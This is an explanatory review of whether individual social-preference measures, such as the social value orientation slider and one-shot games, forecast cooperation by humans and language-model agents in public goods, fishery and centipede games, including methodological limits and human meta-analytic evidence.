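# How well individual social-preference measures of language models predict their play in groups

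## Individual measures, group games and what counts as a forecast

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often work as agents. A developer gives a model a goal and some tools, and the model makes decisions on a user's behalf. Several agents may have to share a resource, such as a budget or a block of computing time. Each can do better for itself by taking more, but if they all do, they all end up worse off. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma. For decades they have studied how people behave in such dilemmas, often using small games played for real money. More recently, researchers have had language models play the same games.

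A researcher can ask a single model to split 100 points with a stranger and get an answer in seconds, whereas a group of agents playing many rounds needs far more computation. The quick test can stand in for the slow one only if it predicts how groups behave. If a model shares fairly when tested alone, will a group of such models cooperate? Psychologists have long asked the same kind of question about people, and they call this property predictive validity: how well scores on a measure forecast behaviour observed separately.

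### Measuring a model on its own

Researchers use individual tests to try to measure a model's social preference, meaning how much weight its choices give to other players' payoffs as well as its own. They have the model play one-shot games, give it a questionnaire, or ask it what it intends to do.

A one-shot game is a game that players play only once. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. In the trust game, a sender passes on part of an endowment, the amount grows, and the receiver decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both players earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one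 defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Some of these games measure social preferences more directly than others. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) through a battery of games and took human benchmarks from meta-analyses. In those benchmarks, dictators give away 28% of their endowment on average, while proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40%. The responder's power to reject the offer probably accounts for much of that gap. Responders reject 16% of offers, so a high offer may reflect a self-interested proposer's caution rather than generosity. In the trust game, people send half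 of what they have and return 37% of what they could. A sender who expects a generous return may send a lot out of self-interest, but the receiver moves last and gains nothing by giving. The dictator's gift and the trust receiver's repayment are therefore cleaner measures of a preference than the other choices, which also depend on what a player expects from its partner.

The standard questionnaire is the slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed to place people on one continuous scale. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) describe its items as generalized dictator games in which the exchange rate between one's own money and the other person's varies. The respondent picks one of nine splits on each of six items, and the answers yield a score called social value orientation (SVO), expressed as an angle:

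SVO = arctan( (mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50) )

Each mean covers all six answers, and subtracting 50 moves the origin to the centre of the scale. Murphy and colleagues call a person altruistic above 57.15 degrees, prosocial between 22.45 and 57.15, individualistic between −12.04 and 22.45, and competitive below −12.04.

The angle is easier to interpret after scoring two answer sheets by hand. One respondent always chooses the option that gives it the most points, and the other always chooses the most equal split available. Each pair in the table lists the respondent's own points first and the other person's second.

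| Item | The nine splits run from … to … | Most for self | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 50) to (50, 100) | (100, 50) | (75, 75) |
| 2 | (85, 15) to (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
| 3 | (50, 100) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) to (85, 15) | (85, 15) | (63, 68) |
| 5 | (85, 85) to (85, 15) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 6 | (100, 50) to (85, 85) | (100, 50) | (85, 85) |
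| Mean | | (92.5, 55.8) | (82.2, 74.7) |
| Angle | | 7.8° | 37.5° |

Every split on item 5 gives the respondent 85 points, so a respondent who cares only about its own points has no reason to prefer one, and its angle can fall anywhere between −7.82 and 7.82. The category boundaries lie halfway between the scores of ideal types like this one. For example, the boundary at 22.45 is the midpoint between 7.82 and 37.09, the lowest angle possible for someone who always maximises the two players' total.

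Someone who wants the largest total can score anything from 37.09 to 52.91, and someone who wants equal shares scores 37.48. The six items therefore cannot reliably tell the two apart, so Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to do so. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% came out closer to equality and 45% closer to the largest total. The difference could matter a good deal in a group. If the others contribute nothing, a player who wants equal shares has a reason to stop contributing too, unlike one who wants the largest total.

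People's slider scores are stable: when 46 respondents took the test twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at 0.915. Models' scores seem less stable, as Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* that reversing the order of the nine options changes some models' scores.

Stated intentions are the easiest measure to collect, because the researcher only has to ask. A model can describe the strategy it would follow, or the values it would act on, before it plays with anyone. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a model first writes a strategy in ordinary language, with either a collective or a selfish attitude. A second call to the same model translates it into Python code that reads the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Each attitude comes in four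 wordings, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", so that no result depends on a single word. Because the code plays the game, its play can differ from the stated strategy only if the translation is faulty. This is convenient for simulating hundreds of agents, but it can't show whether a model that plays live keeps to what it stated beforehand, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, questioned models in separate calls, so the answers never entered the game, and compared each model's answers with what it contributed. They asked which of two strategies earns more on average, which measures a model's judgement about payoffs, not its intention. A model can judge the payoffs correctly and still not play the strategy that earns more.

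### Two group games

In the public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a pool that grows and then comes back to everyone in equal shares. Bin Tareaf uses four players, who each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, including the one who contributed it, so a player's earnings in a round are:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

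If all four keep their points, each ends the round with 20. If all four give everything, the pool holds 80 and each ends with 32. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the pool holds 60, so the free-rider ends with 44 (20 + 24) and the three givers with 24 each. A lone giver among three free-riders does worst, with 8 points against their 28. Each point contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. Keeping everything therefore earns a player the most whatever the others do, but if all four do so, each ends with 20 instead of 32.

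The slider would forecast group play almost perfectly if each player valued every other player's points at a fixed fraction *w* of its own. A player with *w* = 0.2 would answer the slider as the self-interested sheet does and score 7.8 degrees, while one with *w* = 0.8 would score 37.1. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a point loses 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, so contributing is worthwhile when 1.2*w* exceeds 0.6, or when *w* is above one half. Four players with *w* = 0.8 would contribute everything and earn 32 points each, while four with *w* = 0.2 would contribute nothing and earn 20 each.

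This assumes that the weight stays the same whatever the others do, but many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to. It also assumes that the player works out the payoffs correctly, which a language model may not do.

The second setting is the common-pool resource, a shared stock that runs out if its users take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a fishery of this kind. Each month, five agents decide how much to catch from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. From a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, but a joint catch above 50 tons shrinks the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. The agents can talk between harvests.

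Cooperating in the fishery means holding back, not contributing as one does in the public goods game. The fishery's rounds are also linked, which matters for forecasting. One month of greedy fishing lowers what everybody can catch afterwards, whereas a bad round in the public goods game leaves the next round's payoffs unchanged. Small differences in individual restraint can therefore decide whether the fish stock survives.

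Some researchers doubt that tests as simple as the one-shot games can forecast play in settings like this. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) describes the objection that real dilemmas unfold over time and players know only part of the state of the world and of what the others are doing, while a game that fits in a small payoff table leaves out both features. The objection is reasonable, but whether these omissions ruin the forecast depends on what the forecast is supposed to get right.

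### Four things a forecast can get right

A study reporting that an individual measure predicts cooperation may be making any of four claims, and one claim can be true of a measure when the others are false.

The most modest forecast is a ranking, in which models that score higher alone also cooperate more in groups. For example, three hypothetical models might give away 10%, 20% and 30% in a dictator game, while groups of their copies contribute 70%, 80% and 90%, respectively, in a public goods game. The dictator game ranks the models perfectly, which is all a developer needs to choose the most cooperative one. But using each model's dictator gift to predict its group contribution would give a forecast 60 percentage points too low every time.

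A correlation can't show whether a forecast gets the level of cooperation right, because adding the same amount to every group result leaves the correlation unchanged. The researcher has to state beforehand how close the forecast must be. Bin Tareaf did this when comparing models with human averages, fixing the margin before the first run. A model's contributions counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −10 and +10 percentage points of the endowment. The same test would work for a forecast built from individual scores.

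Groups with the same average can also take different paths. A group that contributes 10 points in each of ten rounds averages 10, and so does a group that starts at 19 and drops by 2 points a round until it reaches 1. Bin Tareaf tests the direction of contributions separately from their level, and counts a decline only if contributions fall by more than 10 percentage points between the first round and the last in the median run. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so it cannot forecast a path without some assumption about how players react to each other. The same is true of a player's first-round choice, made before seeing anyone act.

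The most ambitious claim is to predict what happens when the partners or the rules change. Piatti and colleagues tested a change of partners with GPT-4o, the best performer in their simulations. Groups of its copies kept the shared resource alive for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs. When the researchers added a newcomer, also GPT-4o, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. These rates probably represent eight and five runs out of fifteen, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though the average survival time also fell, from 9.3 months to 6.6. GPT-4o's score on any individual test would have been identical in the two conditions, so no forecast based on that score alone could have predicted the difference. Tewolde and colleagues report a related problem in repeated games, in which players meet over several rounds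 and see earlier results. They found that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates sharply when a model's co-players vary.

The way a game is presented sometimes changes how a model plays. Qwen3-14B, one of the models Bin Tareaf tested, cooperated 58 percentage points less often in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the prompt listed the two actions in a different order. A forecast that holds for one wording of a game may need retesting for another.

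### One data point per model

All four claims need evidence from many players. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people fill in the slider and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The correlation between score and choice across those 100 people was 0.239, which means that the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. A very steady score can still be a weak forecast. Giving the slider to one language model 100 times, by contrast, produces 100 noisy readings of a single score, which is evidence from only one player.

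The group result usually has the same limitation, because most experiments use self-play, in which copies of one model fill every seat. Thirty runs of a public goods game with four copies of a model give a good estimate of how that model's groups behave, and three thousand runs give a better one. Either way, the model has one individual score and one group average, so it contributes a single point to the graph that relates them.

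The number of models therefore limits how precisely a correlation can be estimated. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The threshold is about 0.58 with twelve models and 0.31 with forty-one. A correlation of 0.5 across eight models is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. These figures also assume that the models are independent, which they are not, because versions from one developer tend to share training data and methods. Seven of the twelve models in Bin Tareaf's study belong to the Qwen family.

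Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) studied the largest set of models, 41, in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science*. They tested whether play in six group games forecasts how well teams of agents write scientific reports. They ran 17,388 simulations under 3,473 conditions, but each model's game scores are the same in every condition, so the predictors take only 41 distinct sets of values. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only a "predictive association". More capable models may play the games better and write better reports for reasons unrelated to cooperation, which is hard to rule out with 41 models.

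Self-play also makes it hard to tell why a group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues point out that when copies of one model fill all the seats, a model that responds to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. They also treat each game as one observation, because the six seats in a game share a history. Counting each seat separately would make the sample look six times larger than it is.

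Mixing models in one group helps with some of this. Huynh and colleagues paired their five models in all ten combinations and formed six-player groups from each pair, with one to five players from the first model, which makes fifty line-ups. This let them observe how each model plays with a different model, but they still had only five individual scores to relate to group results.

Researchers can also get around the limit by assigning the scores themselves. Slumbers and colleagues used a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, for every player and wrote a different orientation into each prompt. Saponara and colleagues gave their models 56 different sets of slider answers from real people, with the instruction to act accordingly. This method can produce as many data points as a researcher needs, but they show how well a model acts out an assigned orientation, not whether its score when tested alone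 predicts its default play, with no personality in the prompt.

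## How far individual measures predict group play in people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared people's social value orientation with their play in social dilemmas. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between a person's orientation and how much they cooperated.

The average correlation of about 0.3, when squared, means that orientation accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's cooperation. If both quantities follow bell curves, someone from the more prosocial half of the population has about a 60% chance of being in the more cooperative half, compared with 50% by chance. Orientation can therefore separate two large groups of people on average, but it predicts any one person's cooperation poorly. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.239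 with the slider measure, slightly below the average.

The correlation also depends on the kind of study:

| Studies | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Participants not paid | 0.39 | 15% |
| Participants paid | 0.23 | 5% |
| Give-some games | 0.29 | 8% |
| Take-some games | 0.22 | 5% |

Balliet and colleagues had predicted that individual measures would forecast play better in unpaid games than in paid ones. A likely reason for the difference is that generosity costs nothing in an unpaid game or on a questionnaire, so people find it easy to be consistent. The measures predict people's play somewhat less well in take-some games, where players draw on a shared stock, as in the fishery, than in give-some games, where they pay into a pool, as in the public goods game.

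Balliet and colleagues also expected orientation to matter more in one-shot games than in repeated ones, but they did not find this. Repeating a game does not seem to disrupt the ranking of people from less to more cooperative, although it may change how much they cooperate overall.

### What people expect of others

A later meta-analysis, which draws partly on the same studies, gives almost the same figure. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, estimated the correlation at 0.317 from 39 samples with 5,521 people. What players expected their partners to do predicted cooperation much better, with a correlation of 0.626. Expectations accounted for 39% of the variation in cooperation, about four times as much as orientation.

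The two predictors overlap a little, because prosocial people tend to expect more cooperation from others (a correlation of 0.207). Pletzer and colleagues estimate that 0.121 of the 0.317 works through expectations and the remaining 0.196 does not. This split assumes that expectations come before choices, but people might instead decide to cooperate and then justify it by assuming that others will too. Against this possibility, they cite an analysis of 104 studies in which the correlation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the decision. This is some evidence for their assumption, but it does not settle which comes first.

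Even people who score as selfish usually cooperate more when they expect their partners to cooperate, although defecting earns more either way. Pletzer and colleagues compared prosocial people with individualists and competitors in the ten samples that allowed it. Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.684 among prosocial people and 0.581 among individualists and competitors, and the difference was not statistically significant.

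These correlations set a modest standard, and they come mostly from small interactions. In 25 of the 33 studies that Pletzer and colleagues used to compare people's expectations, participants played in pairs, and in 23 they played only once. The correlations also relate each person's score to their own choices, so they do not show how well a group's scores predict whether the group succeeds.

### Asking people how they would respond

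A social value orientation (SVO) score is a single number, so it cannot show how a person's giving changes with what others give. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* using the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

Forty-four students in Zurich played a single round of the public goods game in groups of four, with the same payoffs that Bin Tareaf later used for language models. Each student made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. The first was an ordinary contribution of between 0 and 20 tokens. For the second, the student filled in a table with how much they would give for each of the 21 possible average contributions by the other three members.

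Both decisions could affect real earnings. After everyone had finished, a die roll selected one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three members' ordinary contributions counted. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, so the fourth member contributed the amount in row 6 of their table. If that amount was 5, the group's total was 23. The game lasted only one round, so nobody could use a generous table to build a reputation.

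Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators. Four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. In the conditional cooperators' tables, 11.9% of the entries were above the others' average. Thirteen students were free-riders, who wrote zero in every row. Six showed a hump-shaped pattern, raising their contributions until the others gave about 10 and then lowering them, and three fitted none of these patterns. A meta-analysis of later studies, cited in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), found fairly similar proportions, with 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free-riders and 10.4% showing the hump-shaped pattern.

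The students' tables did not perfectly predict their ordinary contributions, even though they made both decisions in one sitting. The 13 free-riders, who wrote only zeros in their tables, still contributed an average of 2.0 tokens, slightly more than the tables predicted. Conditional cooperators contributed an average of 8.4, so the tables ranked the two groups correctly.

Conditional cooperation is hard to explain with the simplest theories of generosity. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that theories of altruism and of the pleasure of giving predict that a person in this game contributes the same amount no matter how much the others contribute. The player with a fixed weight *w* in the previous section does the same.

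### Why identical first rounds can end differently

The table shows what each player who is not a free-rider gives in four hypothetical groups that play ten rounds (author's arithmetic, not experimental data). These players give 10 tokens in the first round and then respond to the average that the other three gave in the previous round.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
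|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players who match the others exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four players who give 80% of the others' average | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Three exact matchers and a free-rider who never gives | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three exact matchers and a free-rider who gives 10 in round 1 only | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Nobody in the second group is selfish in the ordinary sense, but each member gives slightly less than the others did, and after nine rounds of this most of the cooperation is gone. In the third group, each matcher sees two other matchers and one member who gives nothing, so the matchers' contributions fall by a third every round. These exact matchers are more cooperative than the 80% matchers in the second group, but they finish lower because of that one member.

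In the first, second and fourth groups, all four players give 10 in round 1. Only one of these groups will keep cooperating, but a researcher who saw just that round could not tell which. To forecast the outcome, the researcher needs to know how each player responds to others and who their partners are.

The example also shows why a one-shot choice can be a misleading guide to self-interest. Free-riding earns a player the most in any single round, but it can lower the player's total when partners respond to it. Over ten rounds, the free-rider in the third group earns about 235 tokens, which is more than the 206 each of its partners earns but less than the 260 each member of the first group earns.

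### From the tables to ten rounds of play

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested whether people's tables predict how they play over time. The 140 students, again in Zurich, both filled in a table and played ten rounds of the ordinary game. A computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so players had little reason to build a reputation. In each round the students also estimated the average amount the other three members of their group would give, with a small bonus for accuracy.

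Combining the table and the estimate gives a forecast of how much each student will give. If a student expects the others to give 10 and wrote 5 in row 10 of the table, the forecast is 5. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and the order did not significantly affect what students wrote.

Contributions fell in all six sessions, from an average of 8 tokens in the first round to roughly 2 by the tenth. The tables predicted individual play moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between a student's average table entry and average contribution in play. That is higher than the 0.23 that Balliet and colleagues found for SVO in paid studies, but not by much, considering that the table came from the same game, with the same payoffs, on the same day.

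Students also gave more than their tables implied. In Fischbacher and Gächter's regression, contributions depended on both the forecast from the table (with a weight of 0.24) and the student's estimate of what the others would give (0.67). By that equation, the student who wrote 5 in row 10 would give about 7.4 if they expected the others to give 10. The gap shrank with experience. Among the 90% of students whose tables Fischbacher and Gächter could classify, the table's weight rose from 0.39 in the first five rounds to 0.61 in the last five. They suggest that some people gave extra early on to encourage others, even though the groups kept changing.

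The forecast for the group was much better than the forecast for individuals. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated each student with a player that used the student's table and started from the student's real first-round contribution and estimate. The simulated players combined table and estimate with the weights from the regression and revised their estimates as the students had. The simulated decline closely followed the real one, and regressing actual contributions on simulated ones gave a slope of 1.002, where 1 would be perfect. The rank correlation between simulated and actual contributions was only 0.46, but errors about individuals largely cancelled out in the average.

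The simulation was an easier test than a true forecast, because the weights and the rule for revising estimates came from the same ten rounds it reproduced. The tables alone imply that contributions will fall, but predicting how fast is harder. On average, students' tables come close to the rule "give about 1 token plus 0.425 times what the others give". If everyone expected each round to repeat the last, this rule would take a group from 8 tokens to 4.4 in round 2 and 2.8 in round 3. Real contributions fell much more slowly, because people revise their expectations slowly. A new estimate was roughly 57% the old estimate and 42% what the student had just seen.

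The simulations also help explain the decline. When Fischbacher and Gächter made every simulated player an exact matcher, contributions stayed level, so growing pessimism was not the cause. When they gave all players the same average table, contributions fell almost as they did with the students' own tables, except in the last rounds. Free-riders speed up the decline, but contributions also fall without them if people each aim to give a little less than the others.

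Hausladen and colleagues are less confident that people follow a fixed response rule. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated public goods games, and argue that differences in social preferences can explain first-round contributions but not the large swings that follow. They classify 21.4% of players as "Switchers", who go back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and a response table filled in once cannot show when these players will switch.

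Language models may not share the human pattern. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with human players over ten rounds. Human contributions fell, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. A forecast based on the human response rule would therefore have got the direction of change wrong.

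### Preference or confusion

A person who doesn't care about others might still fill in a table where their contributions rise with those of others, because they wrongly believe that giving more earns them more when others give more. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested this in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play with computers. Nobody else gains from these contributions, so concern for others cannot explain them. The participants divided into the same types as before, with about half appearing to be conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and colleagues argue that much of the apparent difference in generosity is a difference in how well people understand the game.

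An earlier experiment, reported by Live Science, had a similar result. Players who knew only that they could put money into a "black box" and get some back contributed about as much as players of the standard game. Players gave less when the researchers showed them a breakdown of the payoffs.

Confusion could also explain the decline over ten rounds, if players gradually learn that contributing costs them money. The standard game makes it hard to distinguish this learning from conditional cooperation, because a player with generous partners also earns more. Someone who gives more after a good round may be returning a favour or repeating what seemed to earn them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) favour the learning explanation in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*.

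Several groups have disputed this. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual income and which maximise the group's. The information had no statistically significant effect on their tables, contributions or expectations. This seems at odds with the black-box experiment, where clearer payoffs reduced giving, although a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) describes a version in which players had limited information, and concludes that simple learning cannot produce the changes over time that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

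In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2016 experiment with a quiz that participants had to answer correctly before they could continue. After the quiz, 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other misunderstood the game, and Wang and colleagues concluded that confusion did not drive cooperation. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, a letter by Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), disputed this conclusion. Wang and colleagues answered another critical letter in *Reply to Strømland et al.*, where they maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. Their results show what people do once they understand the game, but not how much confusion there was in experiments without a quiz.

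In both Zurich experiments, every student answered ten control questions correctly before playing. In Fischbacher and Gächter's reversed sessions, students played ten rounds before filling in the table. If playing had taught them that giving nothing earns the most, they should have written far more zeros than students who filled in the table first. Eighteen of them wrote only zeros, compared with 14 in the other group, and the two sets of tables did not differ significantly.

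Hausladen and colleagues describe the question as unresolved, and say the widely accepted view is a mixture of confusion and social preferences. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. A confused player is probably confused in the same way when filling in the table and when playing, so the table can predict that player's behaviour in the same game whatever the reason behind it. The reason becomes important when the payoffs change. Economists have tested this with people who matched others one for one under the standard payoffs. Most of them also did so under different payoffs, but only where matching made the group better off. One would not expect this from people who had misunderstood the incentives.

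## The social value orientation questionnaire against default play in the centipede game

Scores on the slider questionnaire predict people's cooperation weakly but fairly consistently. Saponara and colleagues tested whether they also predict language models' cooperation by giving the questionnaire to eight models and having them play the two-player centipede game. On average, they detected no relation between a model's own score and its play. When the prompt assigned a model a person's score, however, its play shifted in the expected direction.

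### How the centipede game works

Two players, A and B, take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points. On each turn, the player can take, which ends the game and gives them 75% of the pot and the other player 25%, or pass, which adds 40 points to the pot and hands the decision to the other player. Each player has up to three turns. If B passes on the sixth and last turn, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and split 280 points equally in the "fair-end" version.

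| Turn | Who decides | Points for A and B if that player takes | Weight on the partner's points needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 0.56 |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 | 0.64 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 0.69 |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 | 0.50 (fair-end), none is enough (zero-end) |
| Nobody takes | | 0, 0 or 140, 140 | |

A player who cares only about its own points can reason backwards from the end. On turn 6, B gets 180 by taking and at most 140 by passing, so B takes. A expects this on turn 5 and takes 150 instead of ending up with 60. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so A should take immediately, which gives A 30 points and B 10. This prediction is the same for both versions of the game.

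The last column shows the weight a player must put on its partner's points, relative to its own, before passing is worthwhile (author's arithmetic from the payoffs). For turns 1 to 5, it assumes that the partner will take on the next turn. If A passes on turn 1 and B then takes, A gets 10 fewer points and B gets 50 more than if A had taken, so passing is worthwhile if A's weight is above 0.2.

If the slider measured a stable weight, it would predict play in this game quite well. Two players with a weight of 0.1, who would each score 7.8 degrees on the slider, would stop on turn 1. Two players with a weight of 0.8, who would each score 37.1 degrees, would pass until the equal split in the fair-end version and until B takes on turn 6 in the zero-end version. These predictions assume that each player knows the other's weight, since a player who expects a selfish partner has a reason to stop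 earlier.

### How people played it

The human data come from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) recruited 164 people for the zero-end version and 162 for the fair-end version through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person completed the slider questionnaire, passed a comprehension test on the game and then played two rounds for money, with partners drawn from a group of four.

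Most people didn't stop on the first turn. In the zero-end version, the chance that a player took rose from about 20% on turn 1 to 88% on turn 6. In the fair-end version it stayed between 11% and 27%, and about a quarter of games reached the equal split. These percentages follow from the shares of games that the researchers' statistical model predicts will end on each turn.

Games lasted slightly longer when players had higher SVO scores. Games between two people below the prosocial boundary ended on turn 2.92 on average, compared with 3.43 for two people above it (counting the final split as turn 7). People who took at their first opportunity scored lower than the others, by about 4 degrees in the zero-end version and about 3 degrees in the fair-end version. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but one would expect a small effect in this direction from the meta-analyses of other social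 dilemmas.

A person's weight on others' points may also depend on the game. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model in which all players put the same weight on their partner's points and successful strategies spread by imitation. The weight that best reproduced people's play was 0.1 in the zero-end version and 0.4 in the fair-end version. Both groups came from the same platform through the same filters, so the difference probably comes from the game rather than the people. A questionnaire that gives each person one number can't capture differences between games.

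### Reading choices from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a small piece of text. Saponara and colleagues used these probabilities in place of actual games. For each of the six turns, they described the rules and payoffs to the model, told it that every earlier turn had ended in a pass, and asked for a single letter, X to take or Y to pass. They calculated the model's chance of taking as the probability of X divided by the combined probability of X and Y. They repeated this nine times per turn with different random seeds and averaged the results.

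Multiplying these chances gives the probability of each ending. For example, if a model takes with 20% probability on every turn, 20% of games end on turn 1, 16% end on turn 2, and 26% reach the final split. The calculation describes a game between two copies of the same model, but neither copy plays against a live partner. The method resembles the tables that students in Zurich filled in for the public goods game.

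The researchers computed the slider scores with the same method. They used a model's probabilities for the nine options on each of the six items to calculate how likely it was to produce each of the 531,441 possible answer sheets. Each sheet has an SVO angle, so this gave a distribution of scores for each model, which they averaged.

The study used two kinds of prompt throughout. One tells the model that it is a participant in an experiment and should choose what it prefers. The other tells it that it is an expert on human decisions and should predict what a participant would prefer.

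With no orientation in the prompt, most models played more rigidly than people. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B chose to take at nearly every turn. Only GPT-5.1 cooperated consistently. It always passed in the fair-end version, and in the zero-end version it was unlikely to take until the second half. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell in between, and took less often on some of B's turns than on A's. Each model played much the same way in both versions, unlike the human groups.

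### No detectable link between score and play

Saponara and colleagues compared each model's average slider score with the average turn on which its games ended. They report detecting no effect in either version, and show the comparison in two scatter plots without a test statistic.

With only eight models, this null result is weak evidence. If the true correlation among models were 0.3, as it is among people, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. Using both kinds of prompt gives two data points per model, but they are not independent. The result rules out only a very close match between score and play.

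Another difficulty is that play can change quickly between releases. GPT-5.1 mostly passed from turn 3 onwards, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took with near certainty on those turns. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected GPT-5.1's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but they don't test this explanation.

Cooperation varies similarly between releases in other games, so a developer who has measured one release can't assume that the next will play the same way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so a model that stops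 early in the centipede game can still look moderately cooperative in other games.

### Why a model's score is a weak measure

When Saponara and colleagues reversed the order of the nine options, scores fell on average, although a stable preference would have given the same scores in either order. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower with the reversed list, while GPT-5.4 scored higher.

A habit of choosing by position could produce this pattern. A model that ignores the points and always picks the first option would score 30.5 degrees (prosocial) in the standard order and 14.7 degrees (individualistic) in the reversed order. A model that always picks the last option would move in the opposite direction, from 14.7 to 30.5. A model that picks at random would average about 23 degrees, almost exactly on the boundary between the two categories. These figures are the author's calculations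 from the slider's payoffs, and real models probably combine some preference for position with some attention to the points. Still, a score in the middle of the range may not reflect a social preference at all.

Scores also depended on the wording of the task. They were higher on average under the expert prompt, which asked the model to predict a participant's choice, than under the participant prompt, which asked it to choose for itself. Most models shifted only a little, but GPT-5.4 moved from a self-interested to a prosocial score when the options were in the standard order, so its SVO score should be reported with a description of the prompt. The expert prompt may draw more on what the model has learned about people's generosity than the participant prompt does.

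The average scores also all fell between 8 and 37 degrees, the lowest and highest of the three most common scores in the human sample. This narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect, particularly when reversing a list can move a model across a good part of it. Averaging may hide differences too, because a model that answers selfishly half the time and fairly the other half gets a middling score that matches neither.

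### Assigning a score instead of measuring one

In the second part of their study, Saponara and colleagues included in each prompt one of the 56 sets of human slider answers, the resulting angle, and a label such as "prosocial". In the expert version, the prompt described another participant's choices and asked for a prediction. The researchers then weighted the results by how common each set of answers was among people.

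Models told to act as a more prosocial person were less likely to take. On turn 3 of the fair-end version, the fitted chance of taking falls from 70% at an assigned score of 8 degrees to 35% at 37 degrees. In the zero-end version, it falls from 74% to 50%. The only exception was the last turn of the zero-end version, where a higher score made taking slightly more likely. A prosocial player should take there, because passing leaves both players with nothing.

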